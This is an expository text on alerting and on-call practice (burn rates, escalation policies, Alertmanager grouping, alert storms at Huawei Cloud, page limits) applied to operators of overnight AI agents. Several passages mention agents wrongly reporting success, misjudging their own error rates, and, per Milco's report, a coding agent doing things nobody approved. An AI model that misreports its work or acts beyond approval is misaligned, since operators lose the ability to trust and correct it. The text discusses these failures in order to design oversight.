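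The fastest page, which requires a burn rate of 14.4, can never fire if the target is below about 93%. At most 100% of tasks can fail, so the burn rate cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − SLO). For a 90% target the maximum is 10, even if the agent fails every task. Datadog does not let users create an alert with an unreachable threshold. A threshold can also be reachable but too high to be useful. In Google's *How to alert on SLOs*, a test service with a 95% target had to fail 67% of its requests to set off the one-hour alert.

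Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix the one-hour page for this agent. With one task in the window, the burn rate is either 0 or 10, so the page would either fire after every failure or never fire. The six-hour page still works with a 90% target, because it fires when at least four of the last five tasks have failed, which is a reasonable time to interrupt somebody.

Burn rates also depend on counting failures promptly. A load balancer records a server error immediately, but an agent can wrongly report success, as Microsoft's documentation warns. If the operator doesn't check the night's work until morning, a page based on the last hour will come too late or not at all.

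### Remedies for a fleet and for a single agent

Google suggests several remedies for services with little traffic. The best one for a fleet of agents is pooling, which means counting their tasks together. Suppose a company pools 50 agents like the one above. Together they run about 42 tasks an hour, and seven must fail for the burn rate to exceed the threshold of 14.4. But one broken agent can go unnoticed. If one agent fails every task while the other 49 work perfectly, only 2% of all tasks fail. The burn rate is then 2, so the company gets a ticket after a day and a half but never a page.

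To reduce that risk, Google recommends pooling services that are likely to fail together, for example because they share a database, and keeping slower alerts for each one. Agents that share a model and tools are good candidates for pooling, since a bad update would probably affect all of them. Pooling helps less when an operator has five agents, because together they finish about four tasks an hour and one failure still pages the operator.

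*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' agents, also sets the error budget for a whole fleet. It multiplies the number of decisions the agents make by the share allowed to go wrong, and counts policy breaches and overspending as failures. As the budget shrinks, the agents lose autonomy and people review more of their decisions. This may prevent further mistakes, but it also gives people more to read when the agents are already doing badly.

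Software can instead restrict an agent without asking anyone. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a system that limits what an agent can do when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. Counting actions instead of tasks helps with the shortage of data, since one task can involve dozens of actions. But this method misses mistakes that violate no policy, such as sending the wrong catalogue to the printer.

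Artificial traffic can help a single agent. If its operator adds 180 test tasks with known answers to the 20 real ones each day, one failure no longer sets off a page. However, the tests can hide real failures. If the agent passes them all but fails one real task a day, it fails 5% of its real work but only 0.5% of the total, which is within the 99% target. The operator should therefore count real tasks separately. At 50 cents a task, the limit in one of Microsoft's examples, the tests would also cost $90 a day.

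An easier option is to require a minimum number of failures or tasks before alerting. GitLab added a minimum sample size for customers with little traffic. Grafana Labs' *Best practices for Grafana SLOs* recommends artificial traffic over a minimum number of failures, which it offers as a fallback, and warns that a very quiet service may never reach the minimum. For example, if an alert required two failures within an hour, an agent that does one task an hour could never trigger it.

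The minimum number of failures therefore needs a longer window, which is another of Google's remedies. For the agent with 20 tasks a day, a simple rule would be to file a ticket after two failures in three days. An agent on target would average 0.6 failures in that time. If the agent broke completely, the second failure would come within about two and a half hours, so the long window wouldn't delay the ticket much.

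Lowering the target isn't enough by itself. With a 95% target, the agent is allowed to fail 30 of its 600 tasks a month, but one failure in an hour is still a burn rate of 20, which triggers the fastest page. Google points out that a target is a product decision. At Zalando, a director or vice president approves each target. An operator working alone can ask how many of the month's 600 results they would be willing to redo.

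How much harm an agent's failure does depends on the task. A weak price comparison does less harm than a deleted customer record. For large services, Google suggests grouping requests by importance, with a target of 99.99% for logging in and 99% for background checks that users rarely notice. A fleet of agents could group its tasks the same way, but a single agent's groups would each be too small to give a meaningful failure rate.

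Google's remaining remedy is to change the service so that one failure matters less, for example by having software retry a failed request or save it for later. This suits a single agent well if the software can recognize the failure. The operator can then count a task as failed only if the result is wrong or late after the retries.

None of these remedies produces a failure rate for someone who delegates one large task overnight. Google accepts that investigating every failure of a valuable, one-off request can make sense, but notes that the alert then comes too late to prevent the harm.

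The operator can still apply a burn rate to something the agent uses up, such as money. Microsoft's tutorial sets a daily limit of $50 for an agent and slows it down at 85% of the limit, or $42.50. An agent that spends $10 in its first hour has a burn rate of 4.8 and at that pace will run out of money after five hours. The 85% rule would take effect only after more than four hours, while a burn-rate rule could warn the operator after the first. An agent that spends steadily all day and reaches $42.50 at 11 p.m. will finish within its limit, so the operator doesn't need an alert. Some tasks cost most at the start, and for those the operator would need a higher threshold or a longer window.

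## Evernote's priority levels: who is told, how fast and through which channel

Evernote, a note-taking app with more than 220 million users, ran on its own data centers until December 2016, then moved to Google's cloud. After the move, it had to decide again which problems should wake an engineer. Evernote describes the result in *On-Call*, a chapter of Google's 2018 site reliability workbook.

### Why the old alerts stopped making sense

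Evernote's own data centers had a spare for nearly every component, so the frequent part failures rarely harmed users. Evernote also controlled the whole network, so a few lost packets and a dropped database connection meant that a server was about to fail or a network switch had a fault. An alert about a dropped connection therefore led an engineer to something that needed fixing.

In the cloud, a connection can drop and recover without any broken part for Evernote to replace, because Google moves running virtual machines between physical computers and network delays vary. The old alerts would have become much less precise under the same rules.

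When it moved to the cloud, Evernote began to alert on symptoms, such as slow responses to the app, instead of causes, such as a database query waiting for a locked row. According to Google's *SLO Engineering Case Studies*, its first SLO was 99.95% uptime per calendar month, which allows 21.6 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Evernote's engineers could no longer inspect the hardware, so Evernote and Google agreed to page a Google team as well when a problem threatened this target.

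Evernote reports that its engineers slept more and spent less time on temporary faults, but it doesn't say how many pages they received before and after the change.

The new measurement could miss short outages because it relied on an outside company's probe, which needed at least 75 seconds to register a failure, according to a 2020 follow-up from Google. One of Evernote's main databases sometimes failed and recovered repeatedly through the morning, and some of those failures were too short to count as downtime. (One outage lasted about 2 hours and 10 minutes, six times the downtime allowed for the month.) Evernote later switched to counting users' failed requests.

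### Priority and severity

Evernote sorts everything its monitoring finds into three priority levels:

| Level | What qualifies | Who hears, and how | When someone acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | It affects the SLO, and an engineer can do something about it now | The on-call engineer, by page | Immediately |
| P2 | It affects few customers or none | The team, by email and in an event channel | Next business day |
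| P3 | It is information only, such as data for capacity planning | Anyone who looks at the dashboards or passive emails | No set time |

Each P1 or P2 event also gets a ticket, where the team records the follow-up work and how often the problem has occurred.

Priority is how soon somebody must respond, and severity is how bad the problem is. After a P1 page, the on-call engineer assesses the harm to users and grades the incident from Sev 1 to Sev 3. For a Sev 1, Evernote pages an incident manager and assembles a team, including one person to take notes and another to handle communications. The on-call engineer handles a Sev 2 or Sev 3 alone and writes a shorter postmortem. Evernote keeps a fixed list of criteria for Sev 1, so the engineer can decide quickly whether to call other people.

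A high-severity request can have low priority, and vice versa. In the online shop from the earlier example, permanently deleting 4,000 customer records could do serious harm, but the request can wait until morning. Dropping the wholesale pages from a catalogue does less harm, but the printer's deadline makes that decision urgent. A single scale from "low" to "critical" would misrepresent one of them.

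The labels also vary between companies. A P1 ticket from Evernote to Google's support staff means "major impact to our business", which is closer to a severity than a priority. Datadog's *Notification Preferences* gives P1 alerts and SEV-1 incidents as examples of high urgency. Engineers at Huawei Cloud have complained that the labels can be misleading even within one company.

### How a 99.99% target leads to a five-minute response

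Google's workbook gives three examples of realistic response times, along with what each one demands of the on-call engineer:

- A network outage is costing the company revenue. The engineer has 5 minutes, so she can't travel and must always be within arm's reach of a charged, logged-in laptop. She also has to coordinate closely with the secondary.
- A system that processes customer orders in batches is stuck. The engineer has 30 minutes, which is enough for a quick errand or a short commute without asking the secondary to cover.
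- Backups are failing for a service that hasn't launched. This becomes a ticket for working hours and places no limits on the engineer.

A short response time burdens a team on every shift, including the quiet ones, but a strict SLO may require one. With a 99.99% target, the service can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter. If it fails completely and the alert takes one minute to fire, at most about 12 of those minutes are left for someone to respond and restore the service.

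- If the engineer starts work within 5 minutes, she has 7 minutes left to stop the harm.
- If she misses the page and the secondary gets it 5 minutes later, the secondary may not start until minute 11, with 2 minutes left.
- If the team allows 30 minutes, the outage lasts at least 31 minutes and uses up the allowance for more than two quarters.

Google calls its own version of this calculation simplistic, and it assumes a total outage. If only 10% of requests fail, the allowance lasts 130 minutes, so a 30-minute response is fast enough. The allowance also lasts 130 minutes in a total outage if the service's target is 99.9%.

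*AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes a system Google has started using that intercepts an alert before it reaches a person and spends about two minutes collecting related faults, recent changes and similar past incidents. On a service with a 99.99% target, two minutes of total outage uses 15% of the downtime allowed per quarter, so the extra context has to save the engineer at least two minutes to justify the delay.

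### From triggered to resolved

Datadog's *Pages* describes a page as moving through three states:

1. Triggered: the software has sent the page, but nobody has taken ownership.
2. Acknowledged: somebody has taken ownership, and the software stops notifying people.
3. Resolved: somebody has dealt with the problem, or the monitoring software has detected a recovery, and the page is closed.

An escalation policy is an ordered list of people, with a timeout for each, that controls what happens while a page is in the first state. PagerDuty, which sells paging software, explains its current rules in *Escalation Policy Basics*. The software notifies the first person immediately, then notifies the next if that person doesn't respond before the timeout. It skips any level where nobody is on call. A policy can have up to 20 levels and repeat up to nine times.

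PagerDuty's default escalation timeout is 30 minutes, and the minimum is one minute. A team with a 99.99% availability target that kept the default could use up more than two quarters' allowed downtime before PagerDuty alerted the secondary on-call engineer to an outage. One support team at GitLab uses 10-minute timeouts and repeats its escalation policy five times.

The software can also try several channels for each person. PagerDuty's *Notification Rules* suggests an immediate push notification, a phone call after one minute, then Slack, email and a text message at one-minute intervals. These delays have to fit within the timeout, because an email scheduled for the third minute is too late to help if the policy moves on after two. Datadog explains how to let pages through a phone's Do Not Disturb mode, and suggests email alone for low-urgency pages.

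An engineer can acknowledge a page and fall asleep again. *Repeating acknowledged escalations*, a help page from the paging company incident.io, describes an "acknowledgement timeout" that restarts the escalation policy from the first level if the alert is still firing after a set interval. Datadog also lets people snooze a page, which pauses the escalation without them taking ownership.

If nobody responds, PagerDuty leaves the incident assigned to the last person and eventually stops notifying them. PagerTree moves the alert to a state called "dropped" (*Escalation Policies*). Datadog can be set to mark the page as resolved (*Escalation Policies*), which seems unwise, because a page that everyone missed would look the same as one that somebody fixed.

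### A three-level policy, worked through

Suppose a team uses this policy and runs through it twice:

| Level | Person | Timeout | Chance of missing the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primary | 5 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | Secondary | 5 minutes | 20% |
| 3 | Manager | 10 minutes | 30% |

The primary gets the page at minute 0, the secondary at minute 5 and the manager at minute 10. The second round starts at minute 20 and ends at minute 40. In the slowest successful case, the manager acknowledges the page just before minute 40.

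If the three people miss pages independently, the chance that all of them miss the first round is 10% × 20% × 30% = 0.6%, or about one page in 167. If the second round were independent too, the chance of reaching nobody would be 0.6% × 0.6%, or about one page in 28,000.

The second figure isn't believable. If the primary left her phone in another room at 2:00, it is probably still there at 2:20. A phone company failure, a scheduling mistake or a team flight to a conference can also make everyone unreachable at once. If 1% of pages run into a problem like that, the chance of reaching nobody in the first round is 1% + (99% × 0.6%), or about 1.6%. Neither a second round nor more people can bring it below 1%. Adding a fourth person who misses half of all pages only reduces the first-round figure from 1.6% to 1.3%.

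The team would gain more by removing shared causes of missed pages. PagerDuty recommends several channels because a push notification can still arrive during a phone carrier outage. It also warns that people who delete their notification rules can still be assigned incidents, so a level of the policy can alert nobody without anyone noticing. Datadog sends an email in that situation if the page is urgent, but an email is unlikely to wake anybody. Testing everyone's contact methods, as Datadog advises, would expose both problems.

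The team could also page all three people at once to save time, but PagerDuty warns that notifying too many people can confuse them about who owns the incident.

### When an agent should wait, interrupt or go ahead

Evernote's levels roughly match the destinations for the shop's messages, with P1 as a page, P2 as a ticket and P3 as the digest. The main problem is P2's fixed response time. If an agent asks on Friday night whether Saturday's discount covers gift cards, a reply isn't due until Monday, after the sale. The deadline is often known when the agent asks, so the agent should include it in the question. The software can then start with a quiet channel and page someone only if the deadline gets close. Under the three-level policy above, an answer needed by 3:00 a.m. calls for a page by about 2:15, allowing 40 minutes to reach somebody and 5 for a decision.

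Whether the agent should ask at all depends on three costs:

- cost of going ahead = chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake
- cost of waiting = the harm done by the delay
- cost of interrupting = what the operator would pay not to be disturbed

Suppose it is 1 a.m., the shop's owner will sleep until 7 a.m., and being woken is as bad as losing $60. Each hour of delay normally costs $5. The agent has to choose a layout for a sale page, which is easy to change later, and email a discount code to every customer, which nobody can take back.

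| Step | Go ahead | Wait until 7:00 | Page the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the layout | 20% × $20 = $4 | $30 | $60 |
| Send the email for a sale that starts at noon | 5% × $2,000 = $100 | $30 | $60 |
| Send the email for a sale that starts at 3:00 a.m. | 5% × $2,000 = $100 | $400 in lost sales | $60 |

The agent should choose the layout itself. Even if it guessed wrong every time, the $20 repair would cost less than waiting. It should hold the email for the noon sale until morning and page the owner about the one for 3:00 a.m.

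For the email about the noon sale, sending without asking is better than waiting only if the chance of a mistake is below 1.5%. An agent that believed its error rate was 1% when it was 5% would wrongly send the email without asking. Since agents can misjudge their own work, the owner would do better to set a fixed rule that the agent must ask before any irreversible step.

Such a rule might not produce many questions. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would ask about four of them. The figure is rough because Claude judged each action in isolation, and agents that send emails all day would have to ask more often.

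Claude Code has used a similar rule, at least in some configurations. In July 2026, Milco reported in *Proceed Without Asking* finding an instruction that tells the agent the user "cannot answer questions mid-task". The agent should therefore go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco objected that the premise was false because the user was watching, and that the agent kept doing things nobody had approved.

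Both the instruction and the objection make sense in some circumstances. If the shop's owner is at her desk, an interruption may cost $2 instead of $60, and asking about the layout becomes cheaper than guessing. Under Milco's replacement rule, the agent must refer every technical decision with more than one defensible answer to the user. At 1 a.m., that rule would stop the work at the first layout choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks and severely or irreversibly harmful actions as things to avoid, but an agent can't tell which check-ins are unnecessary unless it knows whether anyone is available.

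### An operator with no secondary

Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to production alerts, can always turn to an on-call engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that it fixes minor incidents by itself but needs a person's approval for critical operations. If it can't find the cause, it escalates immediately and posts a record of its investigation, so the engineer doesn't have to repeat it.

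The shop's owner has no such rotation, so nobody covers for her while she sleeps, and there is no next level to skip to. Repeated calls help a little, but they all depend on her waking up.

Suppose the owner misses 30% of pages at night. The agent's best plan for the 3:00 a.m. sale then depends on what it does when she doesn't answer. If it waits until morning, the average cost is (70% × $60) + (30% × $400), or $162, which is more than the $100 cost of sending the email without asking. If it sends the email, the average cost falls to $72, but she accepts a small risk of a $2,000 mistake while she is asleep. She should choose between these options before she goes to bed. She might also find a reversible substitute, such as announcing the discount on the website, where she can correct it in the morning.

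The agent can also ask many questions earlier. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* suggests having the agent interview the user about anything ambiguous, starting with the questions whose answers would change the design most. Answering a question at 10 p.m. takes the owner a minute or two. She can also grant permission by type of action. Anthropic gives the example of always letting Claude read a calendar but requiring approval before it sends an invitation.

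A friend or relative could act as a secondary contact with a limited role. They may know too little to decide whether the discount covers gift cards, but they could knock on the owner's door or stop the agent.

Acknowledging a question doesn't answer it, so the software should treat a question as resolved only when the agent has its answer. Snoozing the question until 7:00 would be more useful than acknowledging it, because the agent could plan other work for the time until then.

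If nobody answers, the agent can still do several things:

- For a reversible step, choose the option that is easiest to undo and record the choice.
- For an irreversible step, don't treat silence as approval. The exception is a default answer that the owner has agreed to in advance, to apply after a timeout.
- Continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.
- Keep the question open and put it at the top of the morning digest, with a note of what has happened since. If the answer no longer matters, withdraw the question.

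None of these would help with the broken checkout page, because the agent lacks permission to restore the old version. If the owner sleeps through the alert, the shop can't sell anything until 7:00. An operator with no secondary should therefore give the agent permission to undo its own changes before leaving it to work overnight.

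## An alert storm at Huawei Cloud: grouping and removing duplicate alerts

A single failure can set off hundreds of alerts at once, which engineers call an alert storm. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied storms and other alerting problems at Huawei Cloud, which rents out computing power and storage. They analyzed more than 4 million alerts that 2,010 rules produced over two years, and surveyed 18 on-call engineers.

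### Six patterns that slow engineers down

To find bad rules, Yang and colleagues calculated how long engineers took to process each rule's alerts and examined the slowest 30%. To find storms, they counted alerts by hour and region and selected every hour with more than 200 in one region, which is about the most a team can handle. They also read two years of incident reports. Two experienced engineers then judged each candidate, with a third to settle disagreements. Six patterns remained:

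| Pattern | Example | Engineers' view of the effect on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear name or description | "Instance x is abnormal" | All 18 saw an effect, and 11 rated it high |
| Misleading severity | A fault keeps its high label after engineers add a backup that makes it harmless | 16 saw an effect |
| Improper or outdated rule | A rule reports high processor use that customers never notice | 13 rated the effect high |
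| Transient and toggling alerts | An alert keeps firing and clearing itself | 17 saw an effect |
| Repeating alerts | One rule fires over and over for hours | 17 saw an effect |
| Cascading alerts | A full disk stops a database, and both send alerts | All 18 saw an effect |

With 18 people from one company, the difference between 16 and 18 means little. The ratings are also opinions, and the study did not measure how much each pattern delayed repairs. The search for slow rules may have missed alerts like early Gmail's, which engineers could answer quickly without thinking.

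### One morning's storm

One storm at Huawei Cloud lasted from 7:00 to 11:59 a.m. and produced 2,751 alerts, or about nine a minute. An engineer who spent ten seconds on each would have needed more than seven and a half hours. About 30% of the alerts came from a single rule with the lowest severity level, "haproxy process number warning", which concerns a program that spreads requests across servers.

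That morning, 200 rules fired. If Huawei had combined each rule's alerts into one message, its engineers would have received 200 messages instead of 2,751. That is still 40 an hour, whereas Google aims for about one alert per incident. Muting only the HAProxy rule would have left more than 1,900 alerts.

Engineers need to know which services depend on which to reduce 200 messages to a handful. In a simplified example from the study, a storage service reports a full disk at 6:36, and two minutes later a database reports that it can't save changes. An experienced engineer would suspect the disk, because the database keeps its data on that storage service. A newcomer might not, and the runbooks don't help much because each covers a single alert. Only four of the 18 engineers found the company's runbooks helpful, and none of those four had more than three years' experience.

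Huawei's engineers already block useless alerts, combine duplicates and link alerts along known dependencies. They consider these methods effective but have to update them by hand as services change. The company also has guidelines for writing better rules. Sixteen of the 18 engineers agreed that following the guidelines strictly would make diagnosis easier, but in practice people don't.

### How Alertmanager combines alerts

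Alertmanager, the part of Prometheus that sends notifications, combines alerts according to fixed rules. Prometheus' *Alertmanager* gives the example of a network failure that cuts off half the copies of a service from their database. Hundreds of copies may report the same problem, but the engineer wants one page that lists them all. Alertmanager produces it in five steps, using default times that a team can change:

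1. It removes duplicates. Monitoring software re-sends every active alert, usually every 30 seconds to 3 minutes. According to Prometheus' *Sending alerts*, two alerts count as the same one if all their labels match. Labels are short fields such as the rule's name, the cluster of machines and the individual machine. An alert can also carry free text, called annotations, but Alertmanager ignores it when looking for duplicates.
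2. It groups alerts that share certain labels, which the team chooses as the grouping key. If the key is the rule's name and the cluster, all the copies that lost their database in one cluster form one group.
3. It waits 30 seconds after a new group's first alert, so that others can join, and then sends a notification. If an alert clears during the wait, Alertmanager leaves it out.
4. It checks the group every five minutes and sends an update if an alert has joined or cleared. As the consultancy Robust Perception explains, the update covers every alert in the group that is still firing.
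5. It repeats the last notification after four hours if nothing has changed.

With a 99.99% target, the 30-second wait uses about 4% of a quarter's allowed downtime. A shorter wait sends the page sooner but leaves more of the alerts out of the first notification.

Alertmanager has two other features that mute alerts. Inhibition mutes some alerts automatically while a related one is firing. For example, if an alert reports that a whole cluster is unreachable, Alertmanager can mute every other alert about that cluster. Google rarely uses rules that depend on other alerts, but it does mute latency alerts for a data center after engineers have deliberately moved traffic away from it. A silence is a mute that a person sets for a limited time, for example during a repair.

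Silences and inhibition rules can both hide too much. A silence also mutes alerts about a new problem if their labels match. An inhibition rule usually requires the two alerts to share a label, such as the cluster's name, but Prometheus' *Configuration* warns that a label missing from both alerts counts as a match. If engineers forget to label the cluster, an outage in one cluster could mute alerts about another. Inhibition can also fail if the alert about the cluster arrives after the 30-second wait, because the alerts it should have muted may already have gone out.

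### AlertGuardian: software that learns which alerts to drop

Fixed rules are hard to maintain when there are hundreds of thousands of alert rules. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a large internet company with more than 200 systems and over 200,000 alert rules. Most of its systems sent at least 200 alerts a minute on average. Some sent tens of thousands a day when nothing had failed, because their thresholds were too sensitive or machines restarted every night.

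AlertGuardian has three parts:

- A filter drops alerts that look like background noise. It adds a fake alert that fires every minute, and a small machine-learning model learns which real alerts tend to fire alongside it and which share the same details. If an alert's similarity to the fake one is at least 0.7, the filter treats it as noise. (Yu and colleagues write that a higher threshold drops more alerts, but under this rule it drops fewer.)
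- A language model reads the remaining alerts from each minute, together with runbooks and records of past incidents. If it decides that nobody needs to act, it sends nothing. Otherwise it writes a summary with a likely cause and a suggested fix.
- A group of language-model agents proposes changes to the rules that produce noise, and tests the changes on old alerts. Engineers make the final decision.

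On one gaming system, the filter cut alerts from about 300,000 a day to 15,000. A simpler method, keeping only alerts with a high severity label, can achieve part of that reduction. In tests on four systems, AlertGuardian removed 94% to 96% of alerts, and the simpler method removed 84% to 85%. At that rate, the simpler method would leave about 45,000 alerts a day on the gaming system. It also relies on severity labels, which Huawei's engineers found misleading.

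Even 15,000 alerts is too many for people to read. The test data from the gaming system contain 138 incidents in nine days, or about 15 a day. If that rate is typical, the filter leaves almost 1,000 alerts per incident, so the engineers depend on the language model to reduce them further. In the tests, the model was right 98.5% of the time about whether anyone needed to act and identified the correct cause 90.5% of the time. In a pilot on one system, the average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

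Engineers adopted 375 of the 1,174 proposed rule changes, or 32%. They accepted 81% of the proposals to merge redundant rules, but only 11% of those to mute an alert at certain times. Engineers can easily check whether a rule is redundant, but muting an alert every night could hide a real failure at that hour.

The filter may have hidden some important alerts. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for keeping critical alerts was 0.92. If precision and recall were equal, it dropped 8% of the critical alerts. If every alert it kept was critical, it could have dropped as many as 15% with the same score.

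The true share could be higher, because Yu and colleagues used incident reports to decide which alerts were critical. If engineers overlooked a failure and never wrote a report, its alerts counted as noise, and dropping them counted as correct. A filter that removes constant alerts may also drop warnings about a real problem that lasts for weeks, such as the pending quota cut that led to an outage at Google.

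In 2016, Google wrote that it avoided "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds or detect causes automatically. It wanted everyone on a team to understand the path from a fault to a page. It made one exception, for rules that detect an unexpected change in the number of user requests, and it kept those rules as simple as possible.

Malesevic and Heiser (2026), in a blog post also titled *AI in SRE*, explain that a fixed threshold often doesn't suit cloud products whose customers use them in very different ways. Google now supplements its thresholds with software that learns what normal behavior looks like, and an AI agent groups the resulting alerts. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that detecting anomalies in system measurements has proved difficult, since software can easily flag a new feature's launch as a failure.

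AlertGuardian's filter carries more risk than Google's system for adding context to alerts, because if it wrongly drops an alert, engineers may never look at the problem. Irrelevant context from Google's system takes only a few seconds of an engineer's time. A team that uses a filter like AlertGuardian's should log the alerts it drops and check after each incident whether the log contains the earliest warning.

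### Forty agents and one expired credential

Suppose the online shop's owner has 40 agents collecting prices from a supplier's website overnight. They all log in with one credential, which expires at 1:00 a.m. The prices are due at 6:00, and only the owner can renew the credential, so the problem justifies a page.

Each agent finds out when it next tries to log in. The software around it then sends an alert with three labels: the problem (login refused), the credential's name and the agent's number. The grouping key is the problem and the credential. With Alertmanager's default times, the night goes like this:

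| Time | What has happened | Notification |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00:10 | The website refuses the first agent | None yet |
| 1:00:40 | 12 agents are blocked | First message, listing 12 agents |
| 1:05:40 | 21 more are blocked | Update, listing 33 |
| 1:10:40 | 5 more are blocked | Update, listing 38 |
| 1:15:40 | Nothing has changed | None |
| 1:20:40 | The last 2 are blocked | Update, listing 40 |
| 5:20:40 | Nothing has changed for four hours | Repeat, listing 40 |

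The owner gets five messages by 7:00. Without grouping, she would get 80, because each of the 40 alerts would go out separately and repeat after four hours.

Even five may be too many, because the three updates don't change what she has to do and so shouldn't wake her again. If she lengthens the update interval from 5 minutes to 30, there will be one update at 1:30:40 and a repeat at 5:30:40. Four hours is also a long wait before trying again. If she sleeps through the first page and its updates, the repeat leaves her 40 minutes before the deadline, and by then the agents have lost more than 160 hours of working time between them. An escalation policy would call her again within minutes. Repeated calls also need a limit, and Bob, a software agent that pages its operator, has one.

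An agent that has stopped may also stop sending alerts. By default, Alertmanager treats an alert with no end time as resolved if it isn't sent again within five minutes. If each agent reported the problem only once, the update at 1:05:40 would start to list blocked agents as resolved. The software around each agent therefore has to keep re-sending the alert until the agent can log in.

Grouping by cause can also hide an urgent problem. Suppose agent 27 was copying the supplier's new prices into the shop when it lost access, and half the products now show the wrong price. Its alert is one line among 40 in the grouped message. If the owner had an inhibition rule that muted all other alerts from agents with an expired credential, she wouldn't hear about the wrong prices at all. If the grouping key included a label for harm to customers, agent 27's alert would get its own page.

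The best solution is to prevent the storm. The credential's expiry date was known in advance, so software could have filed a ticket a week earlier.

### Questions in free text

The 40 alerts were easy to group because software had labeled them. If the agents wrote their own messages, one might report that the supplier's website had rejected its password. Another might ask for access to the price database, and a third might ask whether it could use last month's prices instead, without mentioning the login. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 234 papers on sorting bug reports, incident tickets and alerts, and describes differences in wording as the main difficulty in detecting duplicates.

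Alertmanager can't solve this problem. If the agent's text is in an annotation, Alertmanager ignores it when grouping. If the text is in a label, every new wording counts as a new alert, so an agent that rephrased its question each time it asked would create a small alert storm by itself. When a tool returns an error, the software running the agent should copy the error code and the credential's name into labels so that Alertmanager can group by them. But a question about the owner's preferences, such as whether a discount covers gift cards, has no error code to copy.

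Language models can connect messages that have few words in common. *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that began with low voltage in a storage drive and eventually reduced the number of successful connections to a database. The paper's software, COLA, first links alerts that have often occurred together or come from related services. It then gives a language model the uncertain pairs and summaries of the runbooks.

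In tests on about 500,000 alerts from a large cloud provider, 89% to 92% of the pairs COLA linked were related, and it found 88% to 94% of all related pairs. Without the language model, both figures were about 60% to 65%. COLA did little better than older methods unless the model had extra training on the company's own alerts. An operator with a few agents has no such training data, although current models may need it less.

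COLA took about seven seconds per pair, so checking all 780 pairs among 40 messages one after another would take more than an hour and a half. A current model could probably read all 40 together and sort them much faster.

Google already groups free text from its users. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe its system, Detectr, which collects complaints from social media, support requests and forums. Detectr removes irrelevant posts, clusters the rest and writes a report on each likely outage. If it puts an unrelated complaint in a cluster, an engineer may notice while investigating, and the mistake probably does little harm.

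A wrong merge is more dangerous when the messages are questions, because one answer then goes to several agents. The closest evidence comes from semantic caching, in which software stores a language model's answers and reuses one when a new question looks similar. *MemBoost* (2026) describes the risk of a false hit, where the user gets the answer to a similar-looking but different question. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested a common caching tool on pairs of questions from Quora. At a loose similarity threshold, about 10% of the reused answers didn't fit.

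That figure may be too high, because the labels in such tests are often wrong. For *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), people checked 75 matches that were labelled wrong but that a language model had classified as right, and found that 66 of the answers could be reused unchanged. The study estimates that 81% of the matches labelled wrong in its Quora data were fine. If the same were true of TweakLLM's matches, about 2% of the reused answers would be wrong.

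Standard wording helps too. In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), about 2% of reused answers were wrong when requests differed only in details such as names. When the phrasing also varied, the software reused fewer answers and made more mistakes. An operator could therefore have agents ask common questions through a form, with separate fields for the action and the exact file or account.

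The form matters because identical words can mean different things in different tasks. Suppose two of the shop's agents ask, "May I delete the old price list?" One means a spare copy, but the other means the only record of what customers paid last year. Software that compares only the wording can't tell the two questions apart, whatever its similarity threshold. If it merges them and the owner says yes, she loses the record.

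Whether to share one answer between merged questions depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose 2% of merges are wrong and answering one more question costs the owner $2 while she is at her desk. For a page layout that costs $20 to redo, sharing the answer has an expected cost of 40 cents, which is less than the $2 for a second answer. For an email to every customer, where a mistake costs $2,000, the expected cost is $40, so she should answer each question separately.

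The software can still show similar questions together, as long as it lists each one with its file or account and lets the owner choose which ones her answer covers. The expired credential needs less care, because she renews it once and each agent can log in again to check that the problem is solved.

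## Page limits and burnout: what Google's rule assumes and what surveys found

Grouping can turn 40 alerts about one expired credential into a single page, but an engineer still has to deal with every separate problem. Google therefore also sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift. An incident here is a set of alerts with the same root cause, which the team would discuss in one postmortem.

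### Where the limit of two comes from

Google estimates that an incident takes six hours on average. That includes finding the root cause, repairing the damage, writing the postmortem and fixing the bugs behind it. The limit follows by division:

- incidents per shift = length of the shift ÷ hours per incident = 12 ÷ 6 = 2

Much of this work can come after the service has recovered. If the database shard fails at 2:00 a.m. and the errors stop at 2:20, the engineer may still have more than five hours of work ahead. A team that counted only the 20 minutes would conclude that it could handle 36 incidents in a shift, which would leave no time to prevent repeats.

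Google gives no data to support its six-hour figure. An example in its 2018 workbook assumes four hours per page, which would allow three pages per shift. A team can calculate its own limit by dividing the length of its shift by its average time per page.

Google's limit of two incidents per shift is a maximum that nobody could sustain for long, because handling two incidents a day for a week would take an engineer 84 hours. Google expects the median to be zero, meaning that at least half of all shifts have no incidents. The median has to be that low because incidents cluster by chance. If they occur independently and at random, a team that averages two per shift will get three or more in about a third of its shifts. If the average is just under 0.7, half the shifts will have no incidents and only about one in 30 will exceed the limit.

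A team can stay within the limit on incidents and still get too many pages. If every incident sets off five alerts, two incidents mean ten interruptions. Google aims for one alert per incident and asks teams to adjust any alert that regularly fires more than once per incident.

Google also worries about how people think under stress. If an alert pages an engineer for the fourth time in a week, and another team's infrastructure caused the first three pages, it is very tempting to assume the same cause without checking.

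### Time on call, and shifts that are too quiet

Google also limits its engineers to spending 25% of their time on call, even when nothing breaks. Half their time is reserved for projects, which leaves up to 25% for other operational work. If a primary and a secondary engineer are on call for a week at a time, a team at one site needs at least eight people to keep each person's share to one week in four.

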